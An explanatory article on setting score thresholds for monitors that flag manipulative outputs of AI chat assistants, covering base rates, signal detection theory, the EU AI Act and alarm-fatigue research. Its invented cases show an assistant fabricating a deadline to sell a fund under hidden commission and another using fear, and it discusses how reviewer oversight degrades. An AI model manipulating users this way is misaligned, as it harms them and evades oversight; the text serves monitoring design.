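# Setting thresholds for manipulation monitors when human reviewers tire of false alarms

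## What manipulation monitors do and who reads their flags

A manipulation monitor is software that scores the outputs of an AI system, usually a chat assistant built on a large language model, for signs of manipulation. When a score passes a preset threshold, the monitor flags the output for a human reviewer, who reads the flag and decides what to do about it. AI companies already combine automated detection with human review for other harms, such as spam, malware and attempts to get help with nuclear weapons.

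Most conversations with an AI system contain no manipulation, so the base rate, the share of outputs that are manipulative, is low. At a low base rate, even an accurate monitor sends its reviewers mostly harmless text. Hospitals, airlines and computer security teams have the same problem with their alarms, and people who see mostly false alarms may respond more slowly to real ones. An operator who lowers the threshold to catch more manipulation may therefore catch less of it. The right threshold depends first on what the monitor is supposed to detect, and then on how reviewers respond to its flags.

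### Manipulation and persuasion by reasons

Researchers usually define manipulation by contrasting it with rational persuasion. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) count any attempt to change a person's beliefs or behaviour as persuasion, and treat manipulation as one harmful kind. Rational persuasion has an open goal and offers facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. It succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's own scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses that scrutiny by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information. Deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, is a special case of manipulation. Manipulation differs from coercion, which forcibly narrows a person's options, and from nudging, which rearranges how the options appear.

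The definition is easy to apply in this invented case. A woman asks a bank's chat assistant whether to move her savings into a certain fund. The bank has instructed the assistant to sell the fund and not to mention the commission. The assistant falsely replies that the offer closes at midnight, that most people her age have already moved their money, and that those who waited regretted it. Few people would hesitate to call this manipulation, because the reply combines false claims, time pressure and a concealed motive.

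A second invented case is harder. A man asks a health assistant to help him stop smoking and mentions his four-year-old daughter. Three evenings later he writes that he is on his way to buy cigarettes. The assistant tells him to picture his daughter at ten, asking where he is. The risk is real, the goal is his own, and the assistant conceals nothing. But the message works through fear, at a moment when he is poorly able to weigh the decision. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, contrasts a model that gives someone facts for a good healthcare decision with a model that uses fear to push someone into a bad one. The smoking message uses fear to push someone towards a good decision, so it matches neither example.

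Definitions also differ on the smoking message. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective that the user cannot see, which would clear the health assistant. A reviewer who applied the Google DeepMind definition could reasonably decide either way. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation and how to separate it from legitimate influence. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) uses a much broader definition, with ten categories of covert influence, including answers so heavily hedged that they commit to nothing and refusals that block legitimate questions. An operator who adopts a list like that will find more manipulation in the same conversations than one who looks only for lies and emotional pressure.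 The definition therefore sets the base rate before anyone chooses a threshold, and it leaves some flags that two careful reviewers would label differently.

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, the damage that manipulation does to a person's reasoning whether or not the manipulation succeeds, from outcome harm, which arises only if the person changes a belief or an action and suffers for it. A monitor reads only text, so it can detect signs of a manipulative process but not what the person later does with their savings, for example.

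### One conversation through the monitor

Suppose the bank's assistant has just written its reply about the midnight deadline. The monitor receives the reply, normally with the earlier turns and perhaps the bank's instructions, and gives it a score of 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. The threshold is 0.7, so the monitor raises a flag and the conversation joins a queue. A reviewer reads it and either dismisses the flag or acts on it. The message to the smoker scores 0.64, so the monitor doesn't flag it and no reviewer sees it. With a threshold of 0.6, both conversations would have reached the queue.

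Working systems for other harms operate in much the same way. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that are versions of Claude, prompted or specially trained to detect particular violations of the company's usage policy. Several can run at once while the conversation continues. Anthropic also summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries, because some misuse shows only in aggregate. The same may be true of manipulation. Smith and colleagues built a conversation-level view into their software on the grounds that small manipulative cues can accumulate over many exchanges. The choice of unit also affects the workload, since a manipulative conversation of twenty replies might produce one flag if the monitor scores the whole conversation, or a dozen if it scores each reply.

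A reviewer's options for handling a true flag depend on where the fault lies. Anthropic's measures against misuse include adding instructions that steer the model's response, stopping the response altogether, and warning the user or closing their account. These measures are suited to cases where the user is misbehaving. In the savings case, the user is the target, and the bank that wrote the instructions is at fault. In other cases, the model developed the tendency during training without anyone intending it. A reviewer of manipulation flags may therefore need to correct the operator's instructions, warn the user, or pass the example to the people who train the model. Speed also matters, because the user will have read the reply before any reviewer does unless the system holds it back.

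### Safety staff, auditors and users

The person who reads a flag is usually an employee or contractor of the company that runs the AI system. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes trained personnel who assess a flagged account or conversation in context. Its *Transparency and content moderation* says only that its team "may review" flagged content. Both pages concern breaches of policy rather than manipulation by the model, but a company that monitored for manipulation could use the same arrangement. Safety staff work through a queue of flags every day, and their review capacity is the number they can examine properly in a given time. Among people who read flags, their position is closest to that of the nurses, air traffic controllers and security analysts whose responses to alarms researchers have studied.

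Outside auditors instead want to know whether a system manipulates people at all, and perhaps how often, so missing one manipulative reply matters less if others like it turn up in the sample. False flags still take up their time. Srivastav and colleagues, who tested detectors with auditing in mind, describe a dilemma in which the detectors either overwhelm auditors with false positives or miss rare but consequential manipulation.

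Users can also read flags directly. Smith and colleagues built an interface, DISARM, that labels manipulative tactics during a chat, explains them, and names the hidden incentive behind them. They had 488 people seek advice from a model that was pursuing a harmful hidden objective. Participants who saw the disclosures shifted their beliefs toward the model's objective 78% less than participants who did not. This is strong evidence that true flags can help the person at risk, but the study provides no evidence about false flags because every participant faced a manipulative model. The researchers caution that poorly calibrated warnings may make people too sceptical of information from AI in general.

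In their preliminary interviews, twelve volunteers liked short labels under the messages themselves but rarely used a side panel that listed every tactic found so far, describing the amount of information in it as overwhelming. They were also less inclined to inspect disclosures when they had already noticed the manipulation. Twelve people from the researchers' own networks cannot support a general rule, but they left some of the material unread even with only one conversation to attend to.

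A false flag wastes a few minutes of a staff member's time, but it may make a user lose confidence in honest advice. The user also has no training or colleagues to help decide whether the flag was right.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Borderline cases aside, every output is either manipulative or harmless, and the monitor either flags it or does not, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Monitor raises a flag | Monitor raises no flag |
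|---|---|---|
| **Output is manipulative** | Hit: the invented midnight deadline reaches a reviewer | Miss: a false claim in a calm tone passes unseen |
| **Output is harmless** | False alarm: an honest, urgent warning to see a doctor tonight reaches a reviewer | Correct silence: a plain answer about opening hours passes unseen |

The hit rate is the share of manipulative outputs that the monitor flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. The positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct, and it depends on both of these rates and on the base rate of manipulative outputs.

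False alarms often come from harmless text that resembles harmful text. In *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, Anthropic reports running a classifier for nuclear weapons misuse on a portion of real traffic. Events in the Middle East had drawn attention to nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A change in what people talk about can likewise alter the number of false alarms from a manipulation monitor, even if its threshold stays the same.

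Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, because the scores of manipulative and harmless outputs overlap. Honest advice can score high when it is urgent or emotional, and skilled manipulation can score low when it is calm. If the operator lowers the threshold from 0.7 to 0.6, the monitor also flags outputs that score between those figures. It then misses fewer manipulative outputs but raises more false alarms. Raising the threshold does the opposite. Reducing both errors at once requires a monitor that better separates the scores of manipulative and harmless outputs.

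A hit in the table means only that the monitor flagged a manipulative output. If the reviewer dismisses the flag, the manipulation continues just as it would have after a miss. If a monitor flags 90 of 100 manipulative outputs and the reviewer acts on half of those flags, only 45 of the outputs lead to action. The choice of threshold should therefore account for the reviewer's attention.

### Three meanings of alarm fatigue

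Alarm fatigue means responding to alarms more slowly or less often after exposure to many that needed no action. These nonactionable alarms may be false, or they may flag something real but unimportant. The term describes a change in behaviour, and people use it for at least three different causes.

One kind of tiredness comes from workload, and it depends on the number of flags relative to review capacity. A reviewer with 400 flags to clear in a day will read each one hastily, even if all 400 are true.

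Learned distrust comes from experience with false flags rather than from the volume of flags. After weeks of false flags, a reviewer comes to expect that the next one will be false too and dismisses it on sight. The reviewer may keep dismissing flags even after engineers have improved the monitor. The resulting failure or delay in responding to true alarms is usually called the cry-wolf effect.

A reviewer who reasonably discounts flags can look the same from outside as one who has tired of false alarms. If one flag in fifty is true, each takes ten minutes to examine properly, and other work is waiting, a quick glance may be the best use of the reviewer's time. In that case, the reviewer is responding sensibly to a poor signal.

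Response times would not show whether reviewers are tired, have learned to distrust the monitor, or are reasonably discounting its flags, but changes to the system might. Halving the number of flags while keeping the same share of true ones should help tired reviewers but make little difference to those who distrust the monitor. Raising the share of true flags, and telling reviewers about it, should quickly end reasonable discounting, whereas learned distrust would fade only with new experience. "Fatigue" is a poor name for reasonable discounting, since rest will not make the flags more accurate.

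### Manipulation and human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers manipulation and human oversight in separate provisions, which apply to different systems. Article 5, which covers manipulation, applies to AI systems generally. Its paragraph 1(a), reproduced in full in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, bans placing on the market, putting into service or using a system that deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur,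 explains that all these conditions must be met. Paragraph 1(b) also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, again where significant harm results or is reasonably likely. Under *Recital 29*, in the Act's preamble, common and lawful commercial practices such as advertising do not in themselves count as harmful manipulation.

The legal test is therefore narrower than the research definition. Akbulut and colleagues note that the Act focuses mainly on harmful outcomes, whereas their own evaluation also considers the manipulative process. A reviewer may therefore be right to confirm a flag on an output that breaks no law. Article 5 also doesn't require anyone to run a monitor.

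The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The overseers must be able to detect anomalies, interpret the output correctly, override it, and stop the system. Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, which include safety components of certain regulated products and systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III. An ordinary chat assistant therefore falls outside it unless its intended purpose brings it in. The bans in Article 5 have applied since February 2025, but the high-risk rules take effect later. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline with updates to October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products.

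Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of that mention. Article 14 does not name the opposite failure, alarm fatigue, in which people give a system's warnings too little weight. Still, it would be hard to argue that an overseer who had stopped reading alerts met the general requirement of effective oversight.

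## Why most flags are false when manipulation is rare

Engineers usually test a monitor on labelled examples before deployment and report its hit rate and false-alarm rate. But reviewers need to know the share of flags that are true, called the positive predictive value (PPV), which can be very low even when both rates look good.

### True and false flags in 100,000 conversations

Suppose a chat assistant holds 100,000 conversations in a week and manipulates the user in 100 of them, or 0.1%. Its monitor has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. (All three rates are invented.) The monitor flags 90 of the 100 manipulative conversations and 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 5,085 flags are true, so the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flags that are true, is about 1.8%. At ten minutes a flag, reviewing them all would take more than twenty full-time reviewers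 a week.

Bayes' rule, the theorem for reversing a conditional probability, gives the same answer for any set of rates. Let b be the base rate, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. The share of all conversations that are manipulative and flagged is b × H, and the share that are harmless and flagged is (1 − b) × F. The PPV is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

PPV = bH / (bH + (1 − b)F)

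With the rates above, this is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.04995), or 0.0177. As a rule of thumb, most flags are false when the false-alarm rate is higher than the base rate.

The flag is still informative. The monitor is 18 times as likely to flag a manipulative conversation as a harmless one (90% against 5%), so a flag multiplies the odds of manipulation by 18. But the odds start at 1 to 999, so a flag raises them only to about 1 to 55.

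People often overlook the starting odds, an error psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease affecting one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. With monitors, people often make the same error by assuming that a 5% false-alarm rate means 5% of flags will be false, when in the example above 98% are.

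Overall accuracy is also a poor guide. The monitor classifies 94,995 of the 100,000 conversations correctly, or 95%, but a monitor that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time.

Improving the hit rate would hardly help the reviewers. If the monitor caught all 100 manipulative conversations and its false-alarm rate stayed at 5%, the PPV would rise only from 1.8% to 2.0%. For half of the flags to be true at a hit rate of 90%, the monitor could raise no more than 90 false flags among the 99,900 harmless conversations. That is a false-alarm rate of about 0.09%, some 55 times lower than 5%.

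A rate that low is also hard to confirm. Suppose engineers run the monitor on 1,000 harmless conversations and it flags none. A monitor with a true false-alarm rate of 0.3% would also flag none about one time in twenty, and its PPV would be 23% rather than 50%. The engineers need tens of thousands of harmless examples that resemble the conversations people actually have with the assistant.

Published test scores can be misleading because benchmarks contain a far larger share of harmful examples than real traffic does. A test with one harmful example in a thousand would be slow and expensive to run. On a test set where half the conversations are manipulative, the monitor in the example would have a PPV of 95%. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) avoids the F1 score, a common measure that combines PPV with hit rate, because it changes with the share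 of harmful examples. If the conversations are similar, hit rates and false-alarm rates carry over from a benchmark to real use better than PPV does, so an operator can put them into the formula with its own base rate.

### Overlapping scores and the choice of threshold

Signal detection theory describes how the hit rate and the false-alarm rate change together when the operator moves the threshold. Engineers developed it for electronic signals, and psychologists then applied it to perception and memory.

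The theory starts from two overlapping distributions of scores, one for harmless conversations and one, higher on average, for manipulative ones. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) describes the simplest version, in which both distributions are normal (bell-shaped) and equally wide. The distance between their means, measured in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, or d′ ("d prime"). The hit rate is the share of manipulative conversations that score above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless ones that do. The operator chooses the threshold, but sensitivity depends on the monitor and the material.

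Wixted shows why it matters to distinguish sensitivity from threshold by comparing two people who take a test of memory for faces. One correctly recognises 84% of the faces seen earlier and wrongly claims to recognise 16% of the new ones. The other recognises 98% of the old faces but also claims to recognise half of the new ones. Averaged over old and new faces, the first person is right 84% of the time and the second 74%, yet d′ is about 2 for both. Their memories are equally good, but the second person says "old" on weaker evidence. Two monitors with different error rates may likewise be equally sensitive and differ only in their thresholds.

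The monitor in the example has a d′ of about 2.9. Given one manipulative and one harmless conversation, a slightly better monitor with a d′ of 3 would score the manipulative one higher about 98% of the time. That is slightly better than the 97% that *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) reports on the same measure for the better two of three widely used blood tests for HIV.

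For half of this monitor's flags to be true, it has to miss most manipulative conversations. At a base rate of 0.1%, a PPV of 50% requires the monitor to be 999 times as likely to flag a manipulative conversation as a harmless one. To reach that ratio, the operator must set the threshold about 3.4 standard deviations above the harmless mean. The average manipulative conversation scores only 3, so most fall below the threshold and the hit rate drops to about 35%. Out of every 100 manipulative conversations, reviewers see about 35, along with about 35 false flags. A monitor would need a d′ of about 4.4 to combine a PPV of 50% with a hit rate of 90%.

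Warnings of rare dangers generally have this problem. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) observe that the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are correct, is often low even for very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds.

The exact figures assume that scores are normally distributed, and this assumption is least secure for the highest scores, which determine the false-alarm rate. Under a normal distribution, a threshold of 3.4 flags the highest-scoring 0.03% of harmless conversations. Real scores may include more extreme cases, for example when novelists ask the assistant to write a seducer's dialogue. The false-alarm rate would then be higher than calculated, and the operator would have to measure it.

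### Weighing misses against false alarms

A PPV of 50% sounds reasonable, but nothing in the arithmetic favours it. The textbook way to choose a threshold is to compare the costs of the two errors. Let C_FA be the cost of a false alarm, which is mostly the reviewer's time, and C_miss the cost of a miss. Take a conversation that has a probability p of being manipulative. Flagging it costs (1 − p) × C_FA on average, because the flag is wasted if the conversation is harmless. Leaving it unflagged costs p × C_miss on average. Flagging is cheaper when the second figure is larger than the first, which rearranges to:

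flag when p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should flag any conversation with a probability of manipulation above 1/51, or about 2%. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each false flag, this ratio makes a missed manipulation as bad as losing just over eight hours of a reviewer's time. That seems too low for the woman with the savings account and perhaps too high for a mildly pushy restaurant recommendation. Any single ratio averages over cases that differ greatly.

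Doctors accept similar odds. Swets and colleagues suggest that a 5% probability of breast cancer might be a suitable threshold for sending a woman for further tests. In their illustration, lowering the threshold to 2% finds 15 more of every 100 cancers but also raises a false alarm for 30 more of every 100 women who have no cancer.

The rule needs a probability, and a monitor's score may not be one. A score of 0.83 does not mean an 83% chance of manipulation unless engineers have calibrated the scores against labelled conversations from real traffic. An equivalent form of the rule separates the evidence in the conversation from the base rate. The likelihood ratio of a score is the probability of that score in a manipulative conversation divided by its probability in a harmless one. The operator should flag when:

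likelihood ratio > ((1 − b) / b) × (C_FA / C_miss)

The first factor is the odds against manipulation, here 999, and the second is 1/50, so the monitor should flag when the likelihood ratio is above about 20. Swets and colleagues give a fuller formula, which engineers derived in 1954 and which also counts the benefits of correct decisions. Plotting hit rate against false-alarm rate for every possible threshold gives a curve called the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC. Its slope at any point equals the likelihood ratio at that threshold, so the best threshold is where the slope equals the right-hand side of the formula.

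The table below shows the monitor with a d′ of 3 at four thresholds. The last column gives the weighted total of errors, rounded to the nearest hundred, with each false flag counted as 1 and each miss as 50. With no monitor, the 100 misses would total 5,000.

| Threshold, in standard deviations above the harmless mean | True flags | False flags | PPV | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.72 | 90 | 4,280 | 2% | 4,800 |
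| 2.50 | 69 | 620 | 10% | 2,200 |
| 2.88 | 55 | 200 | 22% | 2,500 |
| 3.39 | 35 | 35 | 50% | 3,300 |

The textbook rule sets the threshold at 2.50. Only 10% of flags are then true, but with a stricter threshold, the harm from additional missed manipulation would outweigh the reviewers' time saved. A low PPV can therefore be the right choice if reviewers never tire. The PPV is 10% rather than 2% because the 2% applies only to conversations that just reach the threshold, and most true flags score well above it.

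The rule also excludes very lenient thresholds. The 90% hit rate in the first row would be justified only if a miss were about 520 times as bad as a false alarm. The original monitor, with its 5% false-alarm rate, has a total cost of 5,495, which is higher than the total cost of having no monitor. An operator who insists on a PPV of 50% implicitly treats a miss as only about three and a half times as bad as a false alarm, a ratio few operators would defend.

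### Fixed thresholds in HIV tests and aircraft inspection

The right threshold rises as manipulation becomes rarer, because the formula includes the odds against manipulation. Swets (1992), in *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*, complained that people in many important fields did not appreciate even the idea of fitting the threshold to the situation. His two main examples were HIV tests and inspections for flaws in aircraft.

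Swets and colleagues describe how manufacturers set the thresholds of HIV tests for screening donated blood, where a false alarm wastes a pint of blood, and kept them when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people. They also used the same thresholds for very different populations. About 30 in 100,000 low-risk blood donors carried the virus, compared with about 45,000 in 100,000 visitors to methadone clinics. If false alarms and misses are equally bad, the best threshold is a likelihood ratio of around 3,000 for the donors and close to 1 for the clinic visitors. Most positive results can be false even after a second test. In a company workforce with a prevalence of 0.3%, six of every seven people who tested positive on both a screening test and a confirmatory test did not have HIV.

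A company that sells a manipulation monitor with one default threshold may repeat the manufacturers' mistake. Manipulation may be much more common in a companionship app that earns money from long conversations than in a library's help desk. If so, no single threshold would suit both.

In aircraft inspection, missing a crack in a wing can kill everyone on board, while a false alarm takes a sound aircraft out of service. This difference in harm favours a lenient threshold, but cracks are so rare that even moderate or strict thresholds tend to produce, in the words of Swets and colleagues, "an unworkable number of false-positive decisions". They also describe a US Air Force study from the 1970s in which more than 250 technicians at 17 bases examined the same 149 metal specimens. Some technicians raised almost no false alarms and others raised them on nearly every sound specimen, so they had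 no common threshold.

That finding is relevant to reviewers as well as monitors. A reviewer deciding whether to act on a flag also uses a threshold, and two reviewers in the same office may use very different ones.

### Capping false alarms

Many operators would struggle to quantify the harm of a missed manipulation, but they know how many reviewers they employ. They can use the simpler Neyman–Pearson rule, which is to fix the highest acceptable false-alarm rate and then catch as much manipulation as possible within it. Swets and colleagues list this as a possible goal of diagnosis when someone can name the highest tolerable false-alarm rate.

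Suppose the reviewers can handle about 250 flags a week. A cap of 0.2% on the false-alarm rate allows 200 false flags, and the monitor with a d′ of 3 then catches 55 of the 100 manipulative conversations, as in the third row of the table. The operator can set this cap without estimating the base rate or how bad a miss is. But the cap still implies a judgment about misses, because it puts the threshold at 2.88. With these figures, the textbook rule would give that same threshold if a miss were about 16 times as bad as a false alarm.

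In their benchmark for monitors of AI agents, Pramod and colleagues assume that the company running the agent has a fixed budget for false positives, and they compare monitors by hit rate at a false-alarm rate below 10%. That cap is suitable for comparing monitors but much too loose for a review team looking for something rare. At a base rate of 0.1%, a monitor at the cap would raise 9,990 false flags in 100,000 conversations, and at most 1% of its flags would be correct.

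If the base rate of manipulation fell from 0.1% to 0.01%, the textbook rule would raise the threshold from 2.50 to about 3.27 and reduce the false flags from 620 to about 55. A 0.2% cap on the false-positive rate would leave the threshold unchanged. Reviewers would still receive 200 false flags a week but only five or six true ones, and the PPV would fall from 22% to below 3%. Under this cap, twice as many conversations would also produce twice as many false flags, so an operator with a fixed team would do better to cap the number of flags.

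### The reviewer who never tires

An operator who uses the textbook rule assumes that every false flag does the same harm, whether it is the first of the day or the four-hundredth, and that reviewers recognise and act on every true flag. An operator who uses a cap assumes that reviewers give every flag their full attention until the limit is reached. Neither rule accounts for the possibility that reviewers respond less often when a smaller share of flags is true.

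*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) describes this problem in radar systems that warn drivers of an impending crash. Engineers had cheap, reliable radars and good detection algorithms, and some systems combined high detection rates with low false-alarm rates. But collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of alarms would come before a real collision. Experience with other technologies had shown that drivers dislike false warnings, and the researchers argued that the low proportion of true alarms could make the whole system less effective. Distrust may do more damage in a car than in flag review, because a driver has only a second or two to respond and cannot investigate an alarm as a reviewer can investigate a flag.

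Axelsson applied the argument to intrusion detection, in which software searches a computer network's records for signs of attack. He imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations, one security officer and a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day leave about ten records each, so grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day and a base rate of 2 in 100,000. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about 66% of alarms would be true if the detector caught every intrusion, and 58% if it caught a more realistic 70%. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the officer would receive 100 false alarms a day and at most two true ones, a PPV of about 2%. Several of the detectors whose published results Axelsson reviewed had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times his target of 1 in 100,000. He concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms, rather than the ability to recognise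 attacks, limits what such systems can do.

He also believed that if the PPV was low, the officer would quickly learn to ignore every alarm, even if there were few enough to investigate them all. This is a claim about people and does not follow from Bayes' rule. If he was right, capping the workload is not enough, because the officer would still stop trusting a short queue of mostly false alarms. He thought most operators would lose faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. If reviewers of manipulation flags behaved the same way, they would dismiss most flags at the 2.50 threshold, where nine in ten are false, and the 69 hits would lead to very little action.

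The base-rate part of Axelsson's argument has held up well. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research since 2015, describes the constraint as still a primary driver of alert fatigue. It cites measurements from one large security operation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack, a PPV of about one in 10,000, which is far below any in the table.

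His claim about people had weaker support. Axelsson acknowledged that nobody had run experiments on how security officers tolerate false alarms, and he relied on research into the control of power stations, paper mills and large ships. Alarm experiments also tend to use much higher base rates than real monitoring, because participants would otherwise wait hours for a single true event. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, made 30% of the events in a simulated chemical plant critical. Their basic alarm system had a d′ of only 1.7 and the kind of lenient threshold that they say designers often choose to avoid misses, but 43% of its alarms were still true. With the same threshold and a base rate of 0.1%, about 0.2% of its alarms would be true.

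## Laboratory experiments on how people respond to unreliable alarms

Axelsson expected people to ignore an alarm system once most of its alarms were false. Psychologists have tested that idea since at least the early 1980s, usually by giving volunteers a demanding task, interrupting them with alarms of known reliability and recording how they respond. People answer fewer alarms when fewer are true, but how many they ignore also depends heavily on whether they can check an alarm before acting and on how much other work they have.

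### Breznitz's cancelled shocks

Shlomo Breznitz, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, described the best-known early experiments in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He warned volunteers that they were about to receive a painful shock, then cancelled the shock. A three-stage warning gave them three minutes to protect themselves, and most of those who did so acted as soon as the warning began. He also varied the pace of the warnings and the probability of the threat. According to *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, a Nautilus article about disaster warnings, every false alarm made the warning system seem less trustworthy.

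Breznitz's volunteers learned to distrust the source of the warnings. Reviewers of manipulation flags can lose trust in the same way, although they are in no danger of a shock and so have no comparable fear to lose.

### Response times at high and low PPV

Getty and colleagues measured how quickly people responded to warnings while they worked on a tracking task. Bonuses and penalties rewarded both accurate tracking and fast responses, so anyone who attended to a warning risked losing money on the tracking. People responded quickly when the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of warnings that were true, was high, and mostly slowly when it was low. At middling to low values, response times formed a fast and a slow cluster. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports that quick responses predominated in this experiment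 when the PPV was at least 39%, and slow ones predominated at 25%, the lowest value tested.

These participants were more tolerant than Axelsson expected, since they still hurried when about 60% of the warnings were false.

The slowing looks like a response to the payments on offer rather than tiredness. Getty and colleagues calculated that the participants' strategies were close to optimal for those payments, so it was sensible to finish a stretch of tracking before attending to a doubtful warning. With a larger reward for prompt responses, the same people would presumably have tolerated more false warnings before slowing down.

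### Probability matching

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), 138 undergraduates did a demanding coordination task while also receiving alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. The alarms varied in urgency, from a green light with a mild cockpit sound to a red light with an urgent one. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, and the rest responded to all or none. *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), a doctoral thesis with the same number of students and the same reliabilities, reports that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task changed response rates only modestly.

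Psychologists call this probability matching. It appears in many kinds of repeated choice, and Ellerby and Tunney, in *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task*, note that people spread their choices in this way even when it lowers their total reward. The loss is easy to calculate. Suppose a share p of alarms are true, and a person who cannot tell true from false responds to a share q of them. The share of correct decisions is:

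qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

If 25% of alarms are true, someone who ignores them all is right 75% of the time. Matching the response rate to the rate of true alarms, by responding to a random quarter of them, lowers that to 62.5%.

Ignoring every alarm is best only if the two errors are equally bad. With the earlier example's ratio of 50 to 1, a reviewer who could not tell the flags apart at the 2.50 threshold should act on all of them. A reviewer who acted on 10% of flags, to match the PPV, would act on only about seven of the 69 true ones.

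Manzey and colleagues found a different mix of strategies when they tested a wider range of reliabilities. Their 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant, doing mental arithmetic to order supplies while an alarm system checked containers of the finished product. When a red light came on, the participant had five seconds to send the container back for rework or let it pass, and could not check whether the alarm was right. The system always had a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40%. The researchers changed only the base rate of bad containers, from 5% to 81%, which moved the PPV from 10% to 90%. Participants first practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer for each mistake, and then saw a table of the system's actual performance.

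By the second block of 100 containers, participants responded to about 16% of alarms when 10% were true and to nearly all of them when 70% or 90% were true. When 50% or fewer were true, the average response rates looked like probability matching, but many individuals behaved differently. Of the 35 participants in those conditions, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms and three responded to almost all. The other 16 responded to some alarms, usually a somewhat larger share than were true. When half the alarms were true, this group responded to 66%.

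The practice and the table both made the odds plain, which may explain why fewer people matched than in the study by Bliss and colleagues. An average can mislead the manager of a review team in the same way. A team that acts on half its flags may have two reviewers who act on every flag and two who act on none.

Participants lost two points whether they ignored a true alarm or responded to a false one, so those who ignored nearly all the alarms at a PPV of 10% or 30% were maximising their scores. Manzey and colleagues call this a rational choice, "albeit not with respect to safety". They recommend a binding rule to respond to every alarm when nobody can check alarms and misses are much worse than false alarms.

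### Compliance and reliance

People also draw conclusions from an alarm system's silence. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which is assuming that all is well when it is silent.

In theory, compliance and reliance depend on different errors. Compliance should follow the PPV, while reliance should follow the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of silences that are correct. A smoke alarm that goes off whenever somebody makes toast has a low PPV, so its owner may reasonably be slow to look for a fire when it sounds. If it has never missed a fire, the owner has no reason to trust its silence any less.

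Contrary to the theory, Meyer's participants adjusted only partly to the validity of the warnings and kept responding to invalid ones until the end of the experiment. They found invalid warnings especially hard to ignore when the display combined them with the information they were judging.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found that false alarms reduced both compliance (responding when the alarm sounds) and reliance (trusting it when it is silent), whereas misses reduced only reliance. False alarms may therefore also take time from people's other work, because people keep looking for trouble while the alarm is silent.

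Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, pointed out that earlier tests had a weakness because each imperfect system made only one kind of error. In 2012 they tested systems that made both kinds. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of nine digits, each shown for two seconds. Half of the grids contained a 3. In some blocks of trials, a red or green light before each grid showed whether an automated system had detected one.

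The researchers measured trust by the change in each person's threshold, c, for declaring that a 3 was present:

compliance = c without a light − c after a red light

reliance = c after a green light − c without a light

Someone who pays no attention to the red light has the same threshold with and without it and so scores zero for compliance.

Compliance was about the same whether the NPV was 75% or 95%, but reliance depended on the PPV. Participants gave weight to the green light when the PPV was 95% and none when it was 75%, although the green light was right 90% of the time in both groups. Their distrust was misplaced, because the stated predictive values imply that the system with more false alarms missed about 8% of the targets, compared with about 11% for the other system.

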